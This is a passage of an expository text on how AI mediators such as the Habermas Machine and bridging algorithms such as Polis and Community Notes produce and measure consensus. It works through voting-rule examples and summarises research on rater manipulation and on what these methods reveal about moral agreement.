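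The model also doesn't include the fading seen after a single persuasive conversation, because its edits never stop. If residents used the tool for a month and then stopped, the formula implies that their opinions would gradually return to where they began. To check whether the tool was having an effect, a council could ask volunteers to keep their first drafts, then have other residents rate the drafts and the published posts without knowing which was which. A consistent difference in one direction would show that the tool was changing what people said, but the council would need a separate poll to find out whether their opinions had changed too.

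## AI systems that draft consensus statements

An AI mediator combines a group's opinions into one text for the group to approve, whereas a writing assistant edits one resident's post at a time. If the council's online discussion of cages ended with such a text, the council might report that 90% of participants endorsed the town's common position. The AI mediator would have written that position and selected it because people were likely to endorse it.

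The best-studied AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

### How the Habermas Machine works

A typical group has five members, who never speak to one another. They spend about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

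1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, about 65 words long on average.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote.
4. The system treats these predictions as ballots in a simulated election, and the winner becomes a group statement. It repeats the process to produce several group statements.
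5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves, and the system counts their real ballots by the same voting rule.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which the members rank again.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The researchers trained the prediction model on rankings from earlier participants. For each member, it gives every statement a score, and the gap between two scores sets the estimated chance that the member prefers one statement to the other:

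chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives 73%.

Suppose a campaigner, a farmer and a shopkeeper discuss cages, and the system writes only three candidates: ban cages now, keep allowing them, or phase them out over ten years with grants for farmers. The model predicts these rankings:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
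|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | Ban now | Phase out | Keep cages |
| Farmer | Keep cages | Phase out | Ban now |
| Shopkeeper | Phase out | Ban now | Keep cages |

Counting first choices would give a three-way tie. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. The phase-out beats the ban by two votes to one, because the farmer and the shopkeeper prefer it. It also beats keeping cages by two to one, so it wins. The method also keeps near-copies of a statement from splitting its vote, which matters when one model writes all the candidates.

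Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose the campaigner exaggerates, writing that she would rather keep cages than accept a delay. The model then ranks the phase-out last on her ballot. The phase-out still beats the ban and the ban beats keeping cages, but keeping cages now beats the phase-out. Each wins by two votes to one, so the three statements tie. If the system broke the tie at random, the campaigner would have a one-in-three chance of getting her ban and the same chance of getting the result she likes least. A later paper from the developers, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that dishonest opinions could skew the outcome and calls for research on how to detect them.

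In larger groups, the Schulze method can often resolve such a cycle because some victories are bigger than others. Suppose that in a group of seven, five members prefer the phase-out to the ban, five prefer the ban to keeping cages, and four prefer keeping cages to the phase-out. The method measures the strength of a chain of victories by the smallest victory in it. The chain from the phase-out through the ban to keeping cages has a strength of five, while the victory of keeping cages over the phase-out has a strength of only four, so the phase-out wins.

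Honest members can also get the wrong result if the model mispredicts their preferences. If it wrongly predicted that the shopkeeper preferred the ban to the phase-out, the ban would win the simulated election, although two of the three members prefer the phase-out. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues note that such mistakes may be more common for people who struggle to put their views into words or do not write in standard English. They suggest letting members see and correct the predictions. The real ballot is only a partial safeguard, because members cannot vote for a statement that the simulated election has eliminated.

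### Evidence that people prefer the statements

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to act as mediator. They trained these mediators, who were not professionals, to write group statements and offered them a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Nobody wrote critiques in this experiment. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

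The AI's statements were also longer, at about 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Outside raters thought the AI's statements were clearer and captured the majority's view better. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The AI's clearest advantage was speed, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes. The mediators were participants who had just learned the task, and an experienced facilitator might have done better.

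In the main experiments, which did include critiques, members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68% of final choices. They might have favoured it just because they had put more work into it. To test this, the researchers asked 245 new participants to write critiques and then rank revised statements, some of which the system had written using the critiques and some without. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques above the others, so effort alone cannot explain the preference.

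The developers also compared versions of the system with different parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement. The system therefore wins approval largely by predicting which of its drafts people will like.

### What selection does to endorsement

Choosing the most agreeable draft can remove most of the information in a group's approval. Suppose a drafter wants a group to approve a statement against cages. Any single draft has a 30% chance of approval if the case against cages is sound, and a 15% chance if it is unsound. An observer who initially thought the case had a 50% chance of being sound should raise that to about 67% after seeing the group approve the only draft it received.

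Now suppose the drafter writes 16 statements, can predict perfectly which ones the group would approve, and shows it one of those. If each draft's chances are independent of the others', the probability that at least one is acceptable is

1 − 0.70^16 = 99.7% if the case is sound

1 − 0.85^16 = 92.6% if it is unsound

The visitor's probability should rise only to about 0.52. The group endorses the statement as sincerely as before, but the drafter would probably have found something the group would endorse either way.

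The effect is smaller in practice, because one model's drafts resemble each other and its predictions are imperfect. The Habermas Machine is also not set up to favour either side and could have selected a statement in favour of cages, so the winning statement's position may still be informative even when a high endorsement rate is not. To help readers judge the result, the council could publish the number of drafts and have a second group vote on the rejected ones. It could also ask about a statement it had fixed before the discussion began.

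A drafter might also win approval by being vague, although Dong and colleagues found that vaguer statements from this system received weaker support. A drafter might instead introduce a compromise that nobody proposed. In one session on compulsory voting, the winning statement suggested that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion, an idea no participant had mentioned.

Good human mediators do this too, and Tessler and colleagues (2026) say that new syntheses are often part of finding common ground. But a new proposal has had less scrutiny than the positions people brought with them. In the toy election, the farmer may accept the phase-out only because of the grants. If the grants were the system's idea, the group may not have asked who would pay for them. The council could report the group's approval as a reason to investigate the proposal, but reporting that residents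 had called for it would be misleading.

### Approving a statement and changing one's mind

People can approve a group's statement without changing their view on the question, so the researchers asked participants for their own positions before and after the session. They measured each group's agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A group that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100.

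Agreement rose by about eight points on average across the three main sets of groups. In a group of five, one person switching from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in every five groups, or one person in 25. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

The difference between approving a statement and changing one's view is even clearer in participants' own reports. In 60% of rounds, they said afterward that their view had not changed, and in 30%, that it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in 67% of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view. So in at least 27% of rounds (60 + 67 − 100), people thought the statement expressed their view better than their own words did but did not think their view had changed. A council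 that counted all of this approval as persuasion would greatly overstate how often people changed their views.

Some participants changed their views, and reading other people's opinions was not enough to cause this. In a separate experiment, 372 participants rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and agreement within their groups did not change. Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence in the rounds where human mediators had outperformed the AI, so mediation in general may be responsible.

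We cannot tell from these results whether people responded to reasons. A group statement is typically written as what "we" believe, so a member who reads it learns both the arguments for a position and that the group may share it. The conformity experiments showed that apparent agreement can influence people by itself. The researchers tested one version of this explanation and found that groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority were not significantly more likely to move that way. But a member might also defer to a statement that leans towards the minority if it appears to represent everyone's view.

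The agreement score also rises by the same amount whichever side a group converges on. A more informative test is whether separate groups that discuss the same question move in the same direction. The researchers ran this test in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people recruited to match the British population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. Members discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions but heard no expert testimony.

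Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. The evidence for the other three shifts was weaker. Opinion on Brexit did not move.

Many groups could have moved in similar ways because the same good arguments persuaded them, or because the same model tilted all of their statements. The researchers checked whether groups whose statements leaned further towards one side were more likely to move to that side. The estimate was in the direction that a bias would produce, but it was small enough to be due to chance. Because this check compares groups, it could miss a tilt that affected every group equally. That possibility is worth testing because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that language models push posts on some topics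 in a consistent direction.

### How much weight minorities received

To check whether the statements ignored dissenters, the researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a line between disagreement and agreement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the researchers estimated that the first statements were also 29% of the way from the majority's position to the minority's. After the critiques, this rose to 36%.

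On balance, people's opinions moved the other way, toward the majority. The majority gained members in 29 to 32% of rounds, and the minority gained members in 20 to 26%. The concessions in the text may have made it easier for dissenters to join the majority, but the experiments did not test this.

The measure is also a limited test of fairness. A statement could move towards the farmer's position by delaying the ban, yet leave out his reason for objecting, which is that he still owes money on his cages. The software would record the delay as a gain for the minority, but the council would not learn about the debt.

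### Objections to mediation without conversation

The political theorist Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system leaves out deliberation. Participants write and evaluate alone, so nobody has to defend a view to someone who rejects it. The farmer cannot ask the campaigner how small farms would survive a ban, so she never has to find an answer. In his view, the system takes people's preferences as given and searches for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should also help people work out what their preferences ought to be.

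Participants have some indirect exchange, since the group statement can contain other members' reasons and everyone can criticise it. But the experiments cannot show that this is a good substitute for argument, because the people who read one another's opinions without mediation could rate those opinions but not reply. A fairer test would compare the Habermas Machine with a live discussion of the same length.

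Palomo Hernández also objects that the system makes agreement inevitable. It always produces a winning statement, so in his view the process cannot end with the discovery that people's positions are irreconcilable. He thinks the developers misread Habermas, who wanted people to be open to agreement but did not require them to reach it.

Some of his other criticisms are less persuasive. He says the system defines fairness in a utilitarian way, by maximising the group's total satisfaction. This is true of a 2022 predecessor, which chose the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, but the 2024 version counts rankings, which do not record how strongly anyone feels. He also criticises the researchers for using a language model to generate the questions and then removing those likely to provoke offensive comments. But he acknowledges that other organisers could let participants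 choose the questions.

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, the philosopher Volpe (2025) accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but he thinks an AI that generates consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality behind it. He connects these problems to people's practical autonomy. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the experiments' statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation.

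The developers' 2026 paper discusses many of these issues, though it does not name Palomo Hernández or Volpe. Tessler and colleagues argue that private mediation lets people say what they think without worrying about how others will judge them. This could reduce the preference falsification that Kuran described, for instance by letting a farm worker oppose cages without his employer finding out. They concede that participants lose opportunities to build trust and empathy, and that nobody yet knows whether a group needs these to keep supporting an agreement once someone has to carry it out.

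They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. A group statement could therefore record that members agree on one point and disagree on another. They also say that the statements are proposals for people to revise, approve or reject, and should not become binding policy on their own.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the system forces people into a single view. But if members may endorse a statement without believing it, the endorsement rate is not evidence of moral convergence. The design still favours agreement, because members see an honest account of a dispute only if the model predicts that they will rank it highly. The council could correct for this by always adding one option to the real ballot: "We did not reach agreement, and these are the points that divide us."

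### Mediation for thousands of people

The experiments used groups of up to five people, but the developers hope the method will work for thousands. They warn that selecting for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements. It would also be difficult to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included any that nobody had expressed.

One proposal is to divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, then one for each of ten clusters of tables, and finally one for the whole group. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which would make errors easier to find.

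Dividing people up could also erase a minority's view. Suppose 30% of the residents accept cages and the system seats everyone at random. Those who accept cages would have a majority at only about five of the 100 tables. If every table reported only its majority's view, a cluster where most tables accept cages would be extremely unlikely, and the final statement could omit the view of 300 people. The Habermas Machine gave minorities more weight than this in small groups, but nobody has shown that it would still do so through three rounds of combination.

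### Changing who controls the draft

Other designs reduce the mediator's power to decide what the group will vote on. Generative social choice, developed by Fish and colleagues, selects a set of statements instead of requiring a single consensus statement. The set represents people's written opinions proportionally, with mathematical guarantees (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). If 100 residents could publish five statements, for example, a like-minded group of 20 would have a reasonable claim to one. A set of statements about cages might include both the campaigner's view and the farmer's, so readers could see the disagreement that a single compromise would hide.

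Low and colleagues built Habermolt, a public website where many AI agents, each representing one person, draft consensus statements. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion on the user's behalf, propose statements and rank the proposals. The site applies the Schulze method to the rankings to select the winner. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and the site emails them each week to request a review of one of the agent's recent actions.

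This takes much less of people's time than the Habermas Machine does, but the agents may not represent their users well. Low and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 for those that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from agents acting alone began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

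The comparison included only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may differ from those who don't. Still, the result suggests that some of the agreement came from the language models' own tendencies. If so, 100 agents would provide much less independent evidence than 100 people.

When an agent proposes a new statement, the website's voting rule places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking until those agents reconsider. A statement could therefore win partly on rankings that no agent had chosen and no person had seen. By May 2026, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions, or about 15 each, so a user who relied on the weekly email might leave many of their agent's opinions unchecked. The website would have to ask people directly to learn whether they endorse the winning statement.

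In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes giving participants more control over an AI mediator's text. The system would link each clause to the contributions behind it, and could test a link by rewriting the clause without a contribution to see how much it changed. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and people from underrepresented groups could make more challenges than others. People would have to explicitly approve the final statement.

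The system would also choose between drafts differently, adding points for representing the range of opinion and subtracting points for leaving out important critiques. Suppose one draft has predicted endorsement of 0.90 but scores 0.6 for omissions, while another has 0.80 and 0.1. If omissions have a weight of 0.3 and the drafts are otherwise equal, the first scores 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72 and the second scores 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77, so the system would choose the second despite its lower predicted endorsement. Zaghouani suggests that organisers and participants' representatives agree on limits for the weights before the discussion starts. Researchers have yet to test the design with real groups.

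## Algorithms that look for agreement across opposing groups

A council that doesn't want an AI system to draft its statement can let residents write their own statements and use an algorithm only to rank them. Ranking by total support favours whichever side brings more voters. Bridging algorithms instead rank a statement by its support among people who usually disagree.

Suppose 500 residents who side with the campaigner and 500 who side with the farmer vote online on "Hens should not be kept in cages". In the campaigner's group 475 agree, and in the farmer's group 50 agree, so total support is about 53%. A charity then recruits 1,000 more voters, who all join the campaigner's group and agree. Total support rises to about 76%, but support in the farmer's group is still 10%. If the council scores each statement by the lower of the two groups' support rates, this statement scores 10% both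 before and after the charity's recruitment.

The same rule can rank a less popular statement above a more popular one. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) compare a statement that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve with one that 30% and 35% approve. If the parties are the same size, the first has 45% support overall and the second has 32.5%, but the second scores higher. Remesh, a commercial platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding in Libya, scores each statement by its support in the group that approves of it least. Organisers usually name the groups in advance, for example Israelis and Palestinians.

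### From votes to groups in Polis

Polis, the open-source platform that Taiwan used to discuss Uber, identifies groups from the votes. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes the process.

1. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's, one at a time. They can agree, disagree or pass.
2. The software builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.
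3. It compresses this table into a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike are close together.
4. It sorts the people on the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.
5. It estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement, then multiplies the estimates together.

The last step uses two formulas:

estimated agreement in a group = (1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

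group-informed consensus = the product of these estimates over all groups

Small and colleagues call the result "group-aware consensus". The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted, and prevent the software from dividing by zero.

Suppose 90 of 100 voters in a large group agree with a statement, as do 8 of 10 in a small group. The estimates are 91/102 (0.89) and 9/12 (0.75), so the score, which is their product, is 0.67. Then 20 more members of the small group vote, and all disagree. The small group's estimate falls to 9/32 (0.28), and the score falls to 0.25, although total support only drops from 89% to 75%.

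Multiplying the rates can give a different ranking from taking the lowest. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) imagine two groups, with 70% and 30% of the voters, and a statement that 60% of all voters approve. The lowest-rate rule scores the statement highest if 60% of each group approve. The product rule scores it highest if everyone in the small group approves but only 43% of the large group does. Without the added votes, that product is 0.43, compared with 0.36 for equal approval rates. A council that used the product could therefore announce common ground on a statement that most of the larger group had not approved.

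The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 if the software finds two groups and 0.33 if it finds five. The council can use these scores to rank statements within one conversation, but it can't conclude that a town with a top score of 0.6 is more united than one with a top score of 0.4.

Nearly 2,000 people took part in the Uber discussion in Taiwan. After moderation and the removal of people who had cast fewer than seven votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. Participants formed two groups, one in favour of Uber and one opposed. The groups disagreed about whether taxi drivers had bad manners and whether the government already regulated Uber enough, but both wanted drivers to have liability insurance and thought taxi services could improve. Small and colleagues point out that a fixed questionnaire could easily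 have missed this, because several topics divided people under one wording and united them under another.

### Missing votes

Most participants see only a few of the statements. In the Uber discussion, people submitted 197 statements, and the average participant voted on fewer than 11, or about 5% (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, 2022).

Polis counts only actual votes when it scores a statement. If all 100 members of the large group have voted but nobody in the small group has seen the statement, the score is 0.89 × 0.5, or about 0.45. The statement would rank well above one that the small group had seen and rejected. The council could require a minimum number of votes from each group before announcing that the groups agree on a statement.

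To draw its map, however, Polis fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. If 60 people agreed and 40 disagreed, everyone who didn't vote gets +0.2. A farmer who has voted on 8 of 98 statements therefore has 90 average opinions and looks like a moderate. Polis corrects for this by moving people away from the centre of the map:

correction factor = √(all statements / statements the person voted on)

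For the farmer, this is √(98/8), or 3.5. Small and colleagues call the correction "somewhat ad hoc". It also relies on assumptions that fail in newer versions of Polis, which no longer show statements evenly. These versions favour new statements, widely supported statements, and statements that help to place people on the map.

Blair and colleagues tested how much missing votes could distort the ranking. They took surveys from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, in which voters said whether they approved of each candidate, and ranked the candidates by Polis's method on the complete data. Then they hid some of the votes and ranked the candidates again. The rankings became noticeably less reliable once more than half the votes were missing. When the researchers hid votes in the pattern that Polis's own selection of statements would create, rankings at low response rates tended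 to reverse the original order. In the Polis conversations in PrefLib, a public library of voting data, the median share of votes present was 15.5%.

Blair and colleagues applied Polis's method to candidates rather than statements, and they grouped the voters once at the end, whereas Polis updates its groups as people vote. But the method also gave a strange result when no votes were missing. It ranked François Bayrou, a centrist whom 47% of voters approved of, 11th out of 12 candidates in 2007 because of how it had divided the voters.

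They propose using many divisions instead of one. Each statement splits participants into those who approve it and those who don't. For each split, the software can take the lower of the two groups' approval rates for a proposal, then average these rates to score the proposal. Suppose a proposal about hens has 80% support both from residents who want lower taxes and from those who don't. It has 100% support from residents who want a new footpath and 60% from an equally large group who don't. The lower rates are 80% and 60%, so the proposal scores 70%. A system that used only one split would score it 80% or 60%, depending on the split. In the French data, rankings based on such averages stayed much more stable when votes were missing.

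Remesh instead predicts the missing votes. Revel and Pénigaud report that its predictions are about 75 to 80% accurate. If they were 80% accurate for both supporters and opponents, a statement with 10% support in a group of 100 would appear to have 26%, because the software would count 8 of the 10 supporters and 18 of the 90 opponents as supporters. The least popular statements would gain most from the errors, which is a problem for a rule that depends on the lowest support rate.

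### Viewpoints and ratings in Community Notes

Community Notes uses a different method to look for agreement. Users of the social network X write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta has adopted the same core algorithm. It places raters along a scale of viewpoints instead of sorting them into groups:

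predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's intercept + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Leniency is a rater's tendency to call notes helpful. The product of the rater's and the note's viewpoints is positive when they lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note's intercept is the part of its ratings that leniency and shared viewpoint don't explain. The software estimates all of these values from the ratings alone, choosing the ones that best predict those ratings, with a penalty for large values. X generally shows a note to the public when its intercept passes about 0.40.

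In this example, the overall mean is 0.2, no rater is unusually lenient or harsh, and a note has four ratings. Three raters with a viewpoint of +1 find the note helpful, and one with a viewpoint of −1 does not. The values that fit these ratings exactly are a viewpoint of +0.5 and an intercept of 0.3 for the note.

| Rater | Viewpoint | Rating | Rating minus the mean | Part due to viewpoint | Remainder |
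|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +1 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second | +1 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| Third | +1 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fourth | −1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

X doesn't show the note because its intercept, the part of the ratings that viewpoint doesn't explain, is only 0.3. If the software ignored viewpoints, it would average the fourth column and get 0.55, which is high enough to show the note. Another hundred favourable ratings from the first three raters' side would leave the intercept at 0.3, because the note's viewpoint already explains them. If the fourth rater had also found the note helpful, viewpoint would explain nothing and the intercept would be 0.8.

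The example leaves out the penalty on large values, which matters most when a note has few ratings. Otherwise it follows *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026), which describes the intercept as roughly an average of ratings after the software has removed the effects of leniency and viewpoint.

### Biased and coordinated raters

Nobody knows the true helpfulness of a real note, so *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested X's published algorithm on simulated notes and raters with known characteristics. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm did well, missing only 1.3% of the helpful ones. About 7% of the notes it selected for publication were unhelpful.

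The algorithm performed much worse in larger simulations designed to match the pattern of ratings on X, with 10,750 raters, 20,000 notes and fewer than 1% of the possible ratings. It left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished under every condition the researchers tried, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those published were unhelpful. Missing ratings probably explain some of the decline, but the larger simulations also used notes that varied more in helpfulness.

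Truong and colleagues then added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. X's algorithm is designed to remove raters who often disagree with the final outcome, and this worked when there were few of them. But once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they shifted the outcome enough to escape removal, and the algorithm published no helpful notes. The study ran only one simulation for each combination of settings. Also, 12% of the raters meant about 1,300 people, far more than most campaigns could recruit. A group that targeted only certain notes could do damage without breaking the whole system.

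Other coordinated groups might want to promote a poor note. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied this risk using X's public data from January 2025. The model infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so accounts under common control can appear to belong to people who disagree. When these accounts all support a note, this form of astroturfing imitates agreement between opponents rather than support from a large number of people.

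In simulations of the core model, fewer than 10 coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The figure was 7.0% if the coordinated accounts could imitate only a narrower range of viewpoints. Fewer than 10 ratings could not lift any note that scored low enough for X to label it unhelpful. The simulations assumed that nobody else would rate a note after it appeared, but on X a newly visible note attracts more ratings and can lose its status.

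The 10.7% figure does not measure how often anyone has manipulated X, and it leaves out safeguards that X applies outside the core model. X looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. Selvam and colleagues think the last requirement adds little protection against this attack, because the attacking accounts already seem to come from both sides. They expect the search for similar rating patterns to be more useful, especially if a group reuses its accounts.

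X has also added a check as a result of this research. The check calculates a second score from the ratings of people whom X asked to rate the note, through notifications or a feed of notes that need attention. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, X does not show the note as helpful. A coordinated group that picks which notes to rate still can't control whom X asks. According to the researchers' model, a group would need to control about 100 times as many accounts if X asked a random 1% of raters. Like the council's random survey of residents, the check is still open to non-response bias.

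Five of the seven researchers work or have worked on X's Community Notes team, so they were able to deploy the check, but they also have an interest in its reputation. Outsiders can examine their claims because the code and data are public, though this also helps anyone who wants to predict how the algorithm will respond.

### What happens when X displays a note

Community Notes can be useful even if its algorithm is imperfect. Goyal and colleagues cite research finding that displayed notes reduced engagement with misinformation and that people across the political divide trusted them more than labels written by a platform. They also report that people are more likely to retract their misleading posts after a crowdsourced correction.

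Truong and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, particularly for the early spread of a post and for posts from influential users. Between January 2021 and January 2025, X published only 8.3% of the notes that users submitted, after an average delay of 26 hours. By then, most people who would see a post had probably seen it. One study they cite found that X never showed users an accurate note on 74% of the misleading posts that had one, so a strict bridging rule withholds many good notes along with some bad ones.

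Researchers can check a note that corrects the date of a photograph against the findings of professional fact-checkers. They have no similar way to check whether farmers and campaigners who agree about cages have reached the right view, which also limits what this record can show about ethics.

### Bridging scores as moral evidence

Support from an opponent can still be better evidence than support from an ally. Suppose a campaign group would back a statement against cages 90% of the time, whether or not the statement was sound. A farmers' association would back it 40% of the time if it was sound and 10% of the time if it was not. If a visitor starts with a 0.5 probability that the statement is sound, the campaign group's support leaves that probability unchanged, but the association's support raises it to 0.8. Bridging gives more weight to support from opponents, but that support does not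 provide this evidence when a statement would appeal to both groups whether or not it was sound.

The result also depends on how the algorithm groups people. When the council compared support inside and outside the farming district, the lower rate was 25%. If the software had divided residents by age instead, and each age group had been evenly split, the lower rate would have been 50% without anyone changing their opinion. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is "no one 'right way'" to identify groups. In the Uber discussion, Polis's two-dimensional map captured only about 28% of the variation in votes, so people close together on the map could still disagree about a lot.

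Community Notes looks for a single main dimension of disagreement, which Selvam and colleagues say usually corresponds to political orientation. Revel and Pénigaud suggest that the fitting process may produce two opposed camps even when the ratings contain none, though they present this as their understanding of the method, not as an established result. If they are right, some notes have had to win agreement across a divide that the software created.

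A statement can also rank high with very little support. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, with each party unanimous on everything except a couple of issues, where one Republican and one Democrat agree with each other instead of with their parties. A statement of their shared view has 1% support in each party. Under the lowest-rate rule, it outranks a statement with 100% support in one party and none in the other. Polis's added votes happen to reverse the order, giving the first statement a score of about 0.0004 and the second about 0.01, but neither statement represents the whole group. A council should therefore publish each group's support rates along with the ranking.

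People who can't vote have no effect on any of these scores. Suppose a society held a Polis discussion about slavery that only free citizens could join. If slaveholders formed one of the groups and nearly all of them rejected abolition, abolition would score close to zero, however many other citizens supported it. Even if enslaved people could vote, the slaveholders could still keep the score low. The rule that protects a minority from a hostile majority also protects a minority that is doing serious harm. The town has the same problem, because the hens can't vote and the people who profit from cages nearly have a veto.

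Some proposed improvements could make it even harder for an unpopular moral view to gain influence. Goyal and colleagues give more weight to raters whose ratings, once adjusted for viewpoint, best match the quality that the model infers from everyone's ratings. On 45 million real ratings, their method needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy, and it resisted simulated attacks better. That seems useful for checking facts, but on a moral question, someone who saw a wrong that most people on both sides had missed would look like an unreliable rater and lose influence.

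Bridging can also reward statements that almost nobody would dispute. Dong and colleagues found that ambiguous statements did not reliably earn higher bridging scores, but precise statements can be uncontroversial too. "Farmers must give hens clean water every day" might win 98% support from both of the town's groups. With 500 votes in each group, its Polis score would be about 0.96, which would put it at the top of the list. The council could reasonably turn the statement into a rule, but would learn nothing from it about cages.

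Blair and colleagues suggest giving votes on platitudes less weight when software divides participants into groups. This could make the groups more meaningful, but a platitude could still rank first. A person or language model would also have to decide which statements were platitudes. A farmer might think the statement about water is a platitude, while an inspector who has visited his neighbours might not.

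Another response is to publish the disagreement too. Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial Media*, recommend that platforms combine bridging with "balancing", giving a fair share of attention to views that divide people. Halpern and colleagues show why this needs its own rule. If 51% of participants approve one set of statements and 49% approve another, a list of the most popular statements will contain only the first set.

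They propose that if the council publishes ten statements from a discussion among 1,000 residents, then in any group of 100 residents who all agree with some statement, at least one should approve of something on the list. Their algorithm uses earlier votes to choose which statements to show new participants, so it can satisfy this condition without asking everyone to vote on every statement. The council could publish such a list beside the statement about water.

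### From Polis scores to a model's principles

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic used Polis to choose principles for a language model. In its Collective Constitutional AI project, run with the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI system and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers kept statements with high group-aware consensus, combined similar ones and rewrote them as instructions. They then trained a model on the result and compared it with a model trained on a constitution Anthropic had written.

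Participants had more control than in an ordinary survey because they wrote the proposals. But the researchers still moderated the statements, set the minimum score for inclusion, and edited the wording. A proposal with 90% support in one group and 45% in the other would score about 0.4, so the researchers' choice of minimum would determine whether the model was trained on it as a principle.

Selecting principles this way also leaves out most of the questions people need guidance on. If the town used the same method to write rules for a farming chatbot, the chatbot would learn that hens need clean water but would have no rule about cages. When a resident asked about cages, the chatbot's answer would depend on the rest of its training and on how it interpreted broader principles, so the town could not claim to have approved it.

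Later systems, such as the Habermas Machine, have given language models a larger role. Remesh now uses a model to condense its highest-scoring statements into a few new ones, which experts review and participants vote on. Revel and Pénigaud describe a 2025 proposal to simulate citizens' assemblies and use their conclusions to align powerful AI systems with human values.

Revel and Pénigaud oppose using any of these outputs as binding decisions. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it, so people should treat the results as suggestions about which direction to take. A simulated assembly would need particular caution, because its members can raise only the objections a model predicts. In the town, a simulated farmer might agree to phase out cages because the model lacked information about the money the real farmer still owes on them.

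## What separates warranted convergence from manufactured consensus

Outsiders rarely know the two probabilities that the symmetry test compares. But a newcomer who hears that 90% of the town opposes cages can find out who took part in reaching that agreement, what they knew, and whether anyone pressured them. Philosophers have proposed several conditions that an agreement's history should meet. Each condition exposes some manufactured consensus, but each also seems to give the wrong answer in some cases.

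### Agreement among everyone affected

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom Google DeepMind named its AI mediator, made inclusion central to his "discourse ethics". Under his discourse principle, a norm is valid only if it "could meet with the agreement of all those concerned" as participants in a practical discourse (quoted in Blunden, 2003). A practical discourse is an open argument about what to do, in which anyone affected may raise any objection and nobody may use threats to win. Participants must be able to accept the consequences and side effects of everyone following the norm.

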